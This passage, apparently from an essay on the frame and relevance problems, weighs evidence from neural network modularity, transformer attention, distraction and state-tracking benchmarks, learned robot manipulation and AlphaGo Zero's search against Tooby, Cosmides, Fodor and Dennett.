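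Researchers can test this more easily in a network, because they can switch off any unit and see what the network can still do. Katharina Dobs and colleagues did this in 2022 with a convolutional network that had learned to recognise faces and objects. Switching off the units that mattered most for faces damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and switching off the units that mattered most for objects did the reverse. Nobody had divided the network in advance. The processing of other kinds of picture also became separate, to varying degrees.

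Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported similar results for 18 language models in 2025. They looked for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of meaningless words, a method neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas. Switching these units off badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did not. They also looked for units specialised in reasoning and in understanding other people, but the results varied widely, and only some models had them. This is good evidence that training can produce specialised parts, though not that it always does.

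The parts that a network develops in training can be very specific. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found a unit in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, that responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. No engineer designed the unit, although the people who wrote the captions had supplied the connection between these images.

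These parts also bear on Fodor's objection that something general must send each problem to the right specialist. In the network that recognised faces and objects, every picture entered through the same early layers. Training formed both the later specialised parts and whatever routes a picture to one or the other, so the network did not need a routing mechanism before it had specialists.

Tooby and Cosmides would be right to expect specialised parts in a competent system, but a system can either start with such parts or develop them through learning. One learner could start with a part reserved for faces, while another could start with interchangeable units and come to use some of them mainly for faces because doing so reduces its errors. Both would end up with a part whose loss mainly impairs face recognition, so finding that part in an adult brain or a trained network doesn't show whether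 it was there from the start.

We can inspect an artificial network before it is trained. Dobs and colleagues' network started with random weights and the general assumptions about images built into convolution, so no part of it was specialised for faces until training produced one. But it learned from labels that identified whose face was in each picture, so people had told it which differences mattered. Babies get no such labels, yet newborns already turn towards face-like patterns, so human face recognition probably starts with some built-in structure that the network did not need.

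## Telling relevant from irrelevant information

Dennett's robots had to find the fact about the bomb among thousands of others, whereas a network is usually given a picture after the photographer has decided what matters. A transformer might solve the relevance problem without the built-in frames that Tooby and Cosmides thought necessary if it can learn through training which parts of its input to attend to.

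### How attention works

Suppose a language model is given the words "steep river bank" and has to work out what kind of bank this is. The model multiplies the list of numbers at each word's position by three tables of weights to produce three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value is the information itself.

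The network then compares the query at "bank" with the key of each word, including "bank" itself. It multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Let qᵢ be the query at position i, kⱼ and vⱼ the key and value at position j, and d the number of entries in each query and key. The score sᵢⱼ and the share of attention aᵢⱼ are then

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ e^(sᵢₘ).

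The sum runs over all the positions that i can draw on, so the shares add up to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large when the lists are long. Position i then receives the average of the values weighted by these shares, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

Real queries and keys often have about a hundred entries, but the arithmetic is the same with one. If the query at "bank" is 2 and the keys of "steep", "river" and "bank" are 0, 1 and 0.5, the scores are 0, 2 and 1. Since e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, the shares are about 9%, 66.5% and 24.5%. If the values are 0, 10 and 2, where high numbers indicate a connection with water, the position of "bank" receives about 7.1. The network adds this to the list for "bank", and later layers can treat the word as the edge of a river rather than a place to keep money. Each layer does many such calculations in parallel, with different weights.

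The network learns that "river" is relevant to "bank" without anyone programming this in. Its weights start out random, so at first the shares have nothing to do with meaning. If drawing on "river" makes the next word easier to predict, gradient training adjusts the weights so that the score rises in similar cases. The formula is the same for recipes and contracts, and training determines what counts as relevant.

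Attention scores pairs of items in the input rather than larger combinations, so the number of scores grows with the square of the input's length, as it does with the patches of a photograph. This takes a lot of computation, but far less than exponential growth would. One layer can combine two facts, and the next can combine the result with a third. This works less well when no fact appears useful until all of them are combined, as with the hidden bits of a parity rule.

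A transformer's attention scores every position, much as Dennett's robot R2D1 considered every implication, so it doesn't meet the robots' need to ignore irrelevant items without checking them first. But R2D1 kept deriving new implications, and its list had no end. A transformer scores a fixed list of positions, mostly in parallel, which takes little enough computation that it can check them all.

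Irrelevant items still have some effect, because e^s is never zero. If one word has a score of 5 and a thousand others have a score of 0, that word gets only about 13% of the attention, since e⁵ is about 148. With a score of 10, it would get about 96%. The longer the input, the larger the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant words has to be to keep attention on the relevant ones.

### What attention leaves open

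Attention can only select from what is in the input. In a conversation, the user supplies most of that input. When a model works on a large software project, a search program or the model's own earlier steps determine which files it reads, and files it doesn't read get no attention score. Part of the relevance problem is therefore outside the attention calculation. The model can help with that part by choosing what to search for, but it first has to detect that something is missing.

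A model also has knowledge from training, which is stored in its weights rather than given in the input, and it uses this knowledge without searching through it one fact at a time. The simplest kind of transformer uses all its weights to process every word, so a network of a given size takes equally long however many facts it has stored. Many current models save computation by using only some of their weights for each word, which a small trained component selects. Either way, the network avoids the delay that made Dennett's robots fail.

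But a model can fail to retrieve a fact stored in its weights when the fact is needed. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It named the parent of a given celebrity 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Someone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also knows who her son is. GPT-4 often failed to reverse such facts, presumably because people write about Tom Cruise's mother far more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Fodor's botanist, who needs to see that a fact about plants bears on astronomy, may have no familiar cue for making the connection.

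### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

School arithmetic is convenient for testing relevance because a researcher can add a sentence without changing the answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose 100 problems that at least one of their methods could solve, and made many versions of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the task is to work out how much she will spend on soap in a year, which is $48. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. In one attempt, the model treated Maria as buying soap every ten months and answered $960.

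When Codex, an OpenAI model, wrote out its reasoning, it solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size.

Codex solved every version of only 6% of the problems. This figure makes it look weaker than it was, because the researchers tested about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 for only about 13% of problems. The researchers had also picked problems that the models could already solve, so almost any change of wording would probably have lowered the scores a little. But that doesn't explain why irrelevant sentences on the problem's topic lowered them so much more than off-topic ones.

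Simple measures helped a good deal. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%, and to 93.4% when the model also broke each problem into parts first. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the model could usually solve a problem despite the irrelevant information, but it didn't do so reliably.

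*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, introduced a harder test called "NoOp", for "no operation", whose maths problems include statements that seem relevant but require no calculation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. The added statements lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, lost 17.5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns and not really reasoning.

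The early models' errors seem to have a less dramatic explanation, which is that the models learned a rule about relevance that was correct for their training data but wrong for the test. As Shi and colleagues point out, exam problems normally contain only the information needed to solve them, so a pupil or a model trained on such problems can do well by using every number. Some of the statements added to the test problems could also reasonably change the answer, and when a later test of newer models left those out, accuracy dropped much less. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on problems with strong distractors made models better at ignoring distractors, even in problems unlike the training ones.

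### Outdated facts in long conversations

A fact can also be irrelevant because it is out of date. An outdated fact is harder to screen out than an unrelated one, because it is about the same thing as the current fact. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of updates to the same piece of information and asked for the current version. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered nearly perfectly when there were no updates, however long the text was. With updates it often failed, and in one test 331 of its 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the right item.

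Models that reason before answering do far better. In one of the longest tests, conversations of 384 exchanges each contained 256 outdated values before the current one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the current value in only 4 of 36 conversations, even when it could reason briefly. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34. Guo and colleagues also had four reasoning models make bookings and timetables from lists of changing requirements. In the longer lists, 72 of the 96 instructions were about other projects. Each model returned the best possible choice for between 88 and 95 of 96 requests, and the other answers were missing, cut off or in the wrong format.

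The researchers could look inside the smaller models to see why they failed. When Qwen gave an outdated value, a simple classifier that read the network's internal numbers still gave the current value an average probability of about 85%. The network contained the right information but gave more attention to the old values. Several old values with slightly lower scores can together get more attention than the current one, just as a thousand unimportant words can outweigh one important word. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors without retraining, at least when the question asked for the value directly.

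R1 had the same trouble, since it knew where the bomb was but acted as if it didn't. Dennett's distinction between having knowledge and using it therefore applies to neural networks, at least small ones.

Irrelevant text and misleading text also have different effects. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B planning problems about which situations a series of actions could bring about. Padding the problems with unrelated text made no clear difference, but adding a false list of possible situations lowered accuracy by 22.8 percentage points. Failing to check the list is a serious weakness, but it is not a failure to filter out irrelevant information, because the list would have been highly relevant if it had been true.

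### What an action leaves unchanged

For the narrow frame problem, Reiter wrote statements specifying which actions affect which facts. A language model usually has to work this out from an English description, and we can test how well it tracks the facts that stay the same.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) used eight standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods by truck. Each question described a starting situation and 1, 10 or 19 actions, then asked about the result. When GPT-4o had to list the facts about particular objects, it was right 88% of the time after 1 action, 82% after 10 and 67% after 19.

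Some facts in these puzzles never change, such as which places have a path between them. The models did worse on these facts as the number of actions grew, although their accuracy on facts that actions change directly held steady. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlook the permanent facts because no action mentions them. McCarthy and Hayes had to write too many statements about what stays the same, but these models seem to do worse because they get too few such reminders.

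Indirect effects were harder still. A block counted as "stable" if it was on the table with nothing on top of it, so putting a second block on it meant it was no longer stable. GPT-4o answered none of the open-ended questions about such effects correctly, and o1-preview answered 18.4% correctly. There were only a few dozen of these questions, and o1-preview did much better when the questions were true-or-false.

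Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, found mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. They corrected the mistakes they found and tried a different method, in which a model updates the whole situation after each action. They saw the model make both of the errors that the frame problem would lead us to expect. It sometimes changed facts about objects unaffected by the action, and sometimes failed to change facts about affected ones.

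Wu and Liu don't count these errors, but the scores they report limit how common the errors can have been. With the step-by-step method, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the whole situation in one delivery puzzle rose from 74% to 95%, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 100% on several puzzles. But on a puzzle with a long list of connected squares, the method lowered GPT-4o's score from 80% to 53%. The method also depends on a person writing out what each action requires and changes. Reiter's statements contain much of the same information, so the designers had again supplied part of the knowledge themselves.

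*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two kinds of error. Seven newer models were given the stored records of a simulated service, such as a fund manager's holdings, and the program code for an action, and had to say which records would change. The models left everything alone in 99% to 100% of the cases where nothing should have changed, but got the complete result right in only 10% to 23% of the cases where something should have. They got it right in 36% to 72% of cases with a single change, but no model exceeded 4% with five changes.

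These results don't show that the models can work out what stays the same, because they only had to list the changes, and a program then kept every other record as it was. This answer format builds in a default much like Reiter's, so a model that always answered "no changes" would have scored 100% on the first group of cases. The low scores on the second group are partly unfair, because some of the changed records were clock times that nobody could have predicted from the information given, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. In a different test with reasoning, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B was right 76.2% of the time about the immediate result of an action.

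Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models gather the relevant information when they are asked a question. They don't seem to keep a running picture of the situation as they read. This approach avoids what Thielscher called the inferential problem, because the models don't have to carry each unchanged fact forward through every action. But it also leads to predictable mistakes, because the models handle the removal of an object by marking it as something to suppress everywhere.

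Writing the situation down works better. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports tests of transformers that predict what a program does line by line, recording the full state as they go. Most of their failures on long runs began when they wrote down a wrong command, which made everything after it wrong too. When the researchers supplied the correct commands, the models carried the state forward accurately for hundreds of steps.

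Current models still struggle with harder versions. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides such problems into four levels. At the first, a variable gets a value once and keeps it. At the second, a new value can replace the old one, and at the third, the new value can depend on the old one. No tested model, including leading commercial ones, reliably solved the third level.

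Guo and colleagues wrote logs that combine this difficulty with irrelevant information. A warehouse has 16 slots, each holding a parcel, and each line of the log rotates the parcels among two, three or four slots. Some lines don't count because the move was cancelled or only a trial. After 2,048 lines, the model has to name the parcel in one slot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right for 9 of 40 logs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was right for 18, and for nine others it reached its length limit without answering. Both models were right all 40 times when they were given the final contents of the slots instead of the log.

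Part of the difficulty was picking out the moves that mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers on all four trial logs. It got all four right when the researchers removed only the lines that didn't affect the answer, and also when they left those lines in but marked them as cancelled. This is a small experiment, but it suggests that the model could follow a long chain of moves once it no longer had to pick them out.

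Even so, very few mistakes are enough to produce these scores. In one log, Claude Opus 4.8 traced the parcel backwards correctly through 210 moves and then misread one. If a log requires 250 steps, a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete only about 29% of logs without a mistake. The models had to work without tools. Either could probably have written a short program that would have traced the parcel almost instantly.

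### Whether relevance requires a living agent

Relevance is easy to score when a program can check the answer, but in everyday life there is often no agreed answer to check. Oka's benchmark, with its question about which facts matter on the way to the library, is closer to everyday life, but it is weak evidence. Each model answered the same prompt five times, so the high scores show competence in only one imaginary city. The scores are ratings out of ten for qualities such as flexibility and clarity, and a fluent answer may do well on these whichever facts it selects. The right selection is also debatable. The park in bloom is irrelevant to someone in a hurry but might decide the route for someone who likes flowers. A better test would change the traveller's aims and check whether the model's selection changed to match.

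The stronger tests support a fairly optimistic view. Fodor thought no available computational theory of mind could explain how people find what matters among everything they know. Attention lets any item in the input bear on any other, and reasoning models can pick one current fact out of hundreds of outdated ones. But ignoring an irrelevant detail, such as a neighbour's shampoo, is much easier than judging how a new hypothesis would fit with everything else one believes. That judgement was Fodor's other concern, and none of these tests measures it.

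The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and others deny that computers can find things relevant at all. In 2012, Vervaeke and two colleagues argued that relevant things have nothing in common that a theory could describe, so a theory should instead explain how creatures come to find things relevant. They compared this to Darwin's explanation of how organisms become well adapted, which doesn't need a list of features shared by all well-adapted organisms. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and colleagues went further and argued that no algorithm can find things relevant as these creatures do.

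Jaeger and colleagues argue that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself out of what it finds around it, or it dies, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone else thinks. An algorithm works in what they call a small world, where somebody has already defined the problem and the possible moves. Organisms live in a large world, where most information is irrelevant or ambiguous, and they have to pick out what matters before there is a problem to solve. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that this step can't be an algorithm. On this view, a language model has no needs of its own and gets its sense of relevance from the people who wrote its training text.

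There is good evidence that language models borrow their sense of relevance from human writers. People who write about walking to a library mention closed roads but not the absence of elephants, so their text has already been filtered for relevance. Models trained on exam problems learned to treat every number as useful, because exam writers usually include only useful ones. By Tooby and Cosmides's rule against shell games, this seems to move the problem of judging relevance from the models to human writers without solving it. But not all learned relevance comes from human writing. Image transformers learned from photographs that neighbouring patches are relevant to each other, which is a fact about the world even though people took the photographs.

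The claim that no algorithm could tell relevant from irrelevant information is much harder to accept. A programmer has to define one error measure for training, not every situation the model will later encounter, and the trained network can then respond to problems that nobody described in advance. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that predicting the next word is still a small world, however much text it covers. This may be true of the training, but it doesn't follow that the trained network can only deal with situations that someone has already defined. The fact that organisms have needs also doesn't show that only something with needs can tell what is relevant to a goal. A doctor, for example, can work out which symptoms matter to a patient without having the disease.

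Tooby and Cosmides's argument is more convincing about where goals come from. When someone asks a language model the way to the library, the person supplies the need and the model works out what is relevant to it. Dennett's designers did the same for R1 when they gave it the goal of retrieving its battery, so a machine could solve the problem that defeated R1 without having any needs of its own. But Tooby and Cosmides included a goal and a way to tell success from failure among the things a frame has to supply, and language models still get both largely from people.

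## Robots that pick up soda cans

Tooby and Cosmides valued AI research partly because a robot acts in the real world, where anyone can see whether it has succeeded. They noted that researchers were surprised by how hard it was to program a machine to see, move objects or tie shoelaces, which people find easy. They cited "identifying and picking up soda cans in the MIT artificial intelligence laboratory" as an artificially simplified task that still defeated the theories they opposed.

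### A robot built around cans

Tooby and Cosmides don't name a robot, but they were probably thinking of Herbert, which took empty cans from people's desks at the laboratory. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes the robot's more than 40 independent behaviours, which ran on 24 processors. Herbert located cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm, and used a compass and proximity sensors to bring them home.

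Rodney Brooks, who led the group that built Herbert, explained in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) how the robot worked without a central plan. One behaviour looked for can-like shapes in the laser data and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but it sent no signal to the arm. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped. Once sensors on the hand had located the can, the arm moved the hand until the can was between its fingers. An infrared beam ran between the fingers, and the hand closed whenever something broke the beam. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert grasped it and carried on as if it had found the can itself.

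Herbert avoided the problem that defeated Dennett's robots because it had no long list of facts to sort through. Connell had decided in advance what each behaviour would respond to, which makes Herbert a lot like the frog with its bug detector. Herbert worked on processors far weaker than those in a modern phone. But its hand would have closed on a pen as readily as on a can, and Connell would have had to program new behaviours for it to collect plates. Tooby and Cosmides could fairly count Herbert as support for their argument, since its designer supplied domain-specific structure for nearly every step.

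### Movements written as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, took almost the opposite approach. They started with networks that could already describe pictures and answer questions about them, trained mostly on about a billion web pictures with accompanying text. They then trained the networks to control a one-armed wheeled robot, mixing in the web data so that the networks would not forget what they had learned from it.

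RT-2 represents a movement as a short piece of text. Given a camera picture and an instruction such as "pick 7up can", the network outputs eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, three how far to move the hand in each direction, three how to rotate it, and one how far to open the gripper. The robot makes this small movement, and the network receives a new picture. This cycle repeats one to five times a second, depending on the size of the network.

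Seven of the numbers can each take 256 values, so there are 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible movements at every step. At three steps a second, a ten-second attempt to pick up a can has more than 10⁵⁰⁵ possible sequences. Tooby and Cosmides counted only 10¹²⁰ for a whole hour. Training has made the network likely to produce the kind of movement that a human operator made in a similar situation, so it doesn't search these sequences. Sequences close to a successful one can also succeed, because the network can correct a hand that is slightly off course after the next picture.

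The demonstrations came from an earlier Google project called RT-1, in which people steered 13 robots through tasks in an office kitchen about 130,000 times over 17 months. Each demonstration has a written instruction and belongs to one of seven skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. On instructions from the training data, the two main versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, and RT-1's far smaller network succeeded 92% of the time.

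The difference appeared in unfamiliar conditions, where both versions of RT-2 averaged 62% success across new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for RT-1. The larger version scored 96% when the background was only mildly unfamiliar but 35% at an office desk with monitors. The new objects included Pepsi and Red Bull cans, though Brohan and colleagues don't report a separate score for cans.

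RT-2 could also follow instructions about things that did not appear in the demonstrations. When told to push a Coke can onto a picture of a heart, or to put it near a dog or above a star, the larger version succeeded 93% of the time. The smaller version succeeded 20% of the time, and RT-1 never did. The larger version also moved a Coke can to a picture of the right celebrity, such as Taylor Swift, 53% of the time. But the robot learned no new movements from the web data. It could not wipe a surface with a towel or fold one, and it was poor at grasping objects by the handle.

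Brohan and colleagues also trained a network with 5 billion weights from scratch on the robot data alone. It averaged 9% in unfamiliar conditions. The same network scored 42% when it had first been trained on web data, and 44% when the robot training also included web data. But RT-1's network, which had only 35 million weights, scored 32% without that kind of web training, so the 5-billion-weight network was probably too large to learn well from so few demonstrations. The gap between 32% and 62% is therefore a better guide to what the web data contributed than the gains over 9%, although the networks also differ in size and design.

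### Housework in unfamiliar homes

RT-2's demonstrations all came from an office kitchen. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could work in homes it had never been in. The researchers' company, Physical Intelligence, recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources including robot arms fixed in place in other homes, robots in laboratories, and pictures and text from the web.

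People also divided the longer jobs into steps and labelled each one, for example "pick up the plate". In a later phase, experts coached the robot by telling it which step to do next. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the trained network writes down the next step and then produces the movements for it. It sends targets to the motors 50 times a second, and no separate program plans the arm's path or prevents collisions.

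Black and colleagues tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The tasks were to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The researchers report consistent success in all three homes. The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. Three homes is a small sample, and the developer chose the tasks.

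In another experiment, they varied the number of places in the household data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of examples the same, and tested the networks in mock homes. Performance generally improved as the number of places grew. With 104 places, the network did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. If kitchens differed in only 20 respects, with five options for each, combinatorial explosion would produce about 95 trillion kinds of kitchen. The network would have seen almost none of them, so it must have learned from features that many homes share. A network trained only on the household recordings did much worse, so the other data was needed too.

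Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to how well the robot did the household tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object and at choosing the next step. This comparison understates the value of web data, because the network had already learned from the web before Black and colleagues began their training. Leaving out the data from other robots made the robot significantly worse at the household tasks and at handling objects.

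Knowledge from the web alone was not enough either. When GPT-4 chose the steps from a list of common ones, the robot did worse than with any of the six other methods tested, including one with no separate choice of steps. GPT-4's training data presumably included plenty about kitchens, but GPT-4 had not learned from robot data which step should come next. The π0.5 network did slightly better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them.

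### One network for several robots

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is among the strongest robot systems published in 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that this single network matched separate networks the company had tuned for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which nobody had collected folding data. According to the company, experienced human operators do about as well the first time they try to fold a shirt with that robot.

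These results are hard to reconcile with Tooby's iron law, that intelligence about one thing brings stupidity about others. The network learned to make espresso and still folded at least as well as a specialist. It may contain specialised parts, but if so, training produced them.

Entirely new tasks are harder. Physical Intelligence describes only "early signs" that π0.7 can combine what it has learned to do something new. To help the robot, a person can coach it in words, and a second network generates pictures of what the scene should look like after the next stage.

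### Who supplied the frame

The four questions about starting structure, data, error and resources have quite different answers for Herbert and for these newer robots. Connell built information about cans into Herbert's starting structure. RT-2 and π0.5 use a transformer that could have learned about chemistry instead, and their starting structure contains almost nothing about cans apart from a gripper that happens to suit can-sized objects and a format for encoding its movements.

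People supplied most of the missing frame through the data. For RT-2, they sorted the world into kinds of things by writing captions, showed the possible actions by operating the robots, and set the goals in written instructions. Training measured error as the difference between the network's output and the operator's action, so the network never had to determine whether the can had ended up in the robot's hand. For the last phase of π0.5's training, the researchers also removed recordings of failed attempts.

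This is a more obvious relocation than in the case of grammar, because the operators were deliberately showing a robot how to do its job, whereas the people who wrote the web's text were not trying to teach a network grammar.

However, a demonstration contains less information than Connell's programs did. It shows what to do in one situation, but the operators don't specify which features of that situation matter. The network has to solve this part of the relevance problem by learning, for example, that the position of the can matters but the colour of the counter doesn't. RT-2's results with new backgrounds show that it had learned this only in part. With more varied data, π0.5 seems to have learned it better, and it needed a modest amount of household data.

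### Learning without demonstrations

Robots can also learn to pick things up by trial and error. In *QT-Opt* (2018), Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google had seven robot arms practise taking objects out of bins. Nobody showed the arms how to grasp. A simple hand-written program produced the first attempts, most of which failed, and a neural network took over as it improved. After each attempt, another program compared camera pictures to check whether the hand had picked anything up. After about 580,000 attempts, the network could grasp unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. It had also learned to push crowded objects apart before grasping one, though nobody had programmed it to.

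This comes much closer to an escape than RT-2 does. The researchers supplied the bins, the clumsy first program and the definition of success, but no knowledge of how to hold a can or a cup. The arms learned that by handling the objects. But they did only half of the task that Tooby and Cosmides named, because they picked up whatever they could and did not have to identify cans. They also needed far more attempts than any animal could spare.

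Engineers often train a network in simulation to avoid wearing out real robots. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand finished 60% of moderately difficult scrambles and 20% of the hardest. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues described a four-legged robot that had learned to walk in simulation. It completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

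A simulator contains much of what Tooby and Cosmides call the object frame, because its programmers have to specify how solid bodies behave. But real objects in a bin behave the same way, and Google's arms learned to grasp them without a simulator. The simulator mainly made practice faster and cheaper. The programmers also had to define success, which is easier for walking than for housework.

No published robot seems to have learned to clean an unfamiliar kitchen without any demonstrations. An arm that moves almost at random in a full bin will sometimes close on something, so it soon has something to learn from, but random movements will practically never clear a table and fill a sink. A reward given only for a clean kitchen would be like the lock that gives no sign until every dial is right, whereas demonstrations take the robot through the intermediate steps. Practice can still help after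 the demonstrations. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π\*0.6, which uses trial and error to make its general-purpose networks faster and more reliable.

### Is action harder than text?

Physical action is a harder test than text in at least one way, because there is so little data. People have written trillions of words for their own purposes, but until recently hardly anyone had a reason to record the commands that move a robot's arm. The 400 hours of housework used to train π0.5 are about as many hours as a toddler is awake in a month. Robot data is also slower to collect than text, since an hour of robot work takes an hour to record, while a company can copy an existing web page in an instant.

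Robots' slower progress is therefore weak evidence that action needs more built-in structure than language does. Robots improved steadily as their training data went from 3 places to 104, which suggests that more varied data would help further. Videos of people could provide much more data. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported on how robot networks begin to learn from such videos as the networks grow. If that works well, the shortage of data will matter less, though the people in the videos will still be demonstrating what to do.

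Action also has an advantage over text as a test of Tooby and Cosmides's argument, because the world provides some of the feedback. A language model can produce a plausible sentence by imitating people who understood the subject, but a robot arm has to grip the can even if it is imitating people. Google's arms learned to do that with nobody to imitate. The remaining gap between robots and animals is mostly in how fast they learn. A foal can stand within a few hours of birth, after a tiny fraction of the practice that walking robots need, so inborn structure probably saves it a great deal of learning. The robot in the Alps shows that a machine can learn to walk without that structure if it has enough practice and somebody has defined what counts as walking well.

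## Searching in Go and in mathematics

A robot reaching for a can can detect within seconds whether it has grasped it. In a board game, a mistake may become apparent only a hundred moves later, and a player who tried to foresee it by following every continuation would never finish searching. A critic of AI had already made this difficulty a central charge against the field nineteen years before Tooby and Cosmides's chapter.

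### The Lighthill report

Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, had to decide which AI projects to fund. As McCarthy recounts in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, Flowers asked for advice from James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert in fluid dynamics who was new to AI. The council published his survey, with comments from four other researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

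Lighthill named combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments. According to an encyclopedia article, *Lighthill report*, he found that general algorithms soon became too slow to be practical and needed detailed rules of thumb for each problem. Chess programs still played no better than human amateurs. Lighthill expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon the whole category of work that included general-purpose robots. The British government soon withdrew most of its support for AI.

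McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. But they had no general solution, and the most famous success of the next 25 years fitted Lighthill's diagnosis. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. It judged those positions by thousands of features that engineers had chosen and tuned with help from grandmasters.

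### Ten to the power of 360

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The first player has 361 choices and the second has 360, so there are 129,960 ways to play the first two moves and about 16.7 billion ways to play the first four. With roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position and 150 moves in a game, there are 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. Tooby and Cosmides's person, who chooses among 100 possible actions each minute, faces only 10¹²⁰ possible sequences in an hour.

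Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go because nobody could write down how to judge a position. Strong players often see that a group of stones is weak without being able to list the features that make it so. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, therefore learned partly from millions of positions in games between people. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol four games to one, but a follower of Tooby and Cosmides could have argued that its knowledge of what matters in a position came from the human players.

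### How AlphaGo Zero searches

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that was trained without human games. Its single neural network starts with random weights. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the outcome, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

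A search then uses these numbers to decide which moves deserve a closer look. Let P be the network's probability for a move, n the number of looks the move has had, N the number of looks at all moves together, and Q the average outcome estimated so far, which counts as 0 for a move that has had no looks. The next look goes to the move with the highest value of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n).

The real program also multiplies the second term by a constant, which is 1 here. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well. The second is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the program examines a move more often.

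Suppose a position has four legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The search starts with the most probable, A, and the network estimates the resulting position at −0.2. The scores are now −0.2 + 0.5/2 = 0.05 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D, so the second look goes to B. That position turns out to be worth +0.4, which raises B's score to about 0.61, and B gets the next look as well. If later looks confirm the first estimates, the search has this result after 20 looks:

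| Move | Network's probability | Estimated outcome | Looks | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.2 | 3 | 15% |
| B | 30% | +0.4 | 16 | 80% |
| C | 15% | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| D | 5% | none | 0 | 0% |

The network ranked A first, but the search corrected it. The program never examined D or anything that could follow from it. If D is the winning move, a short search will miss it, because the program cannot examine D until N is above 64.

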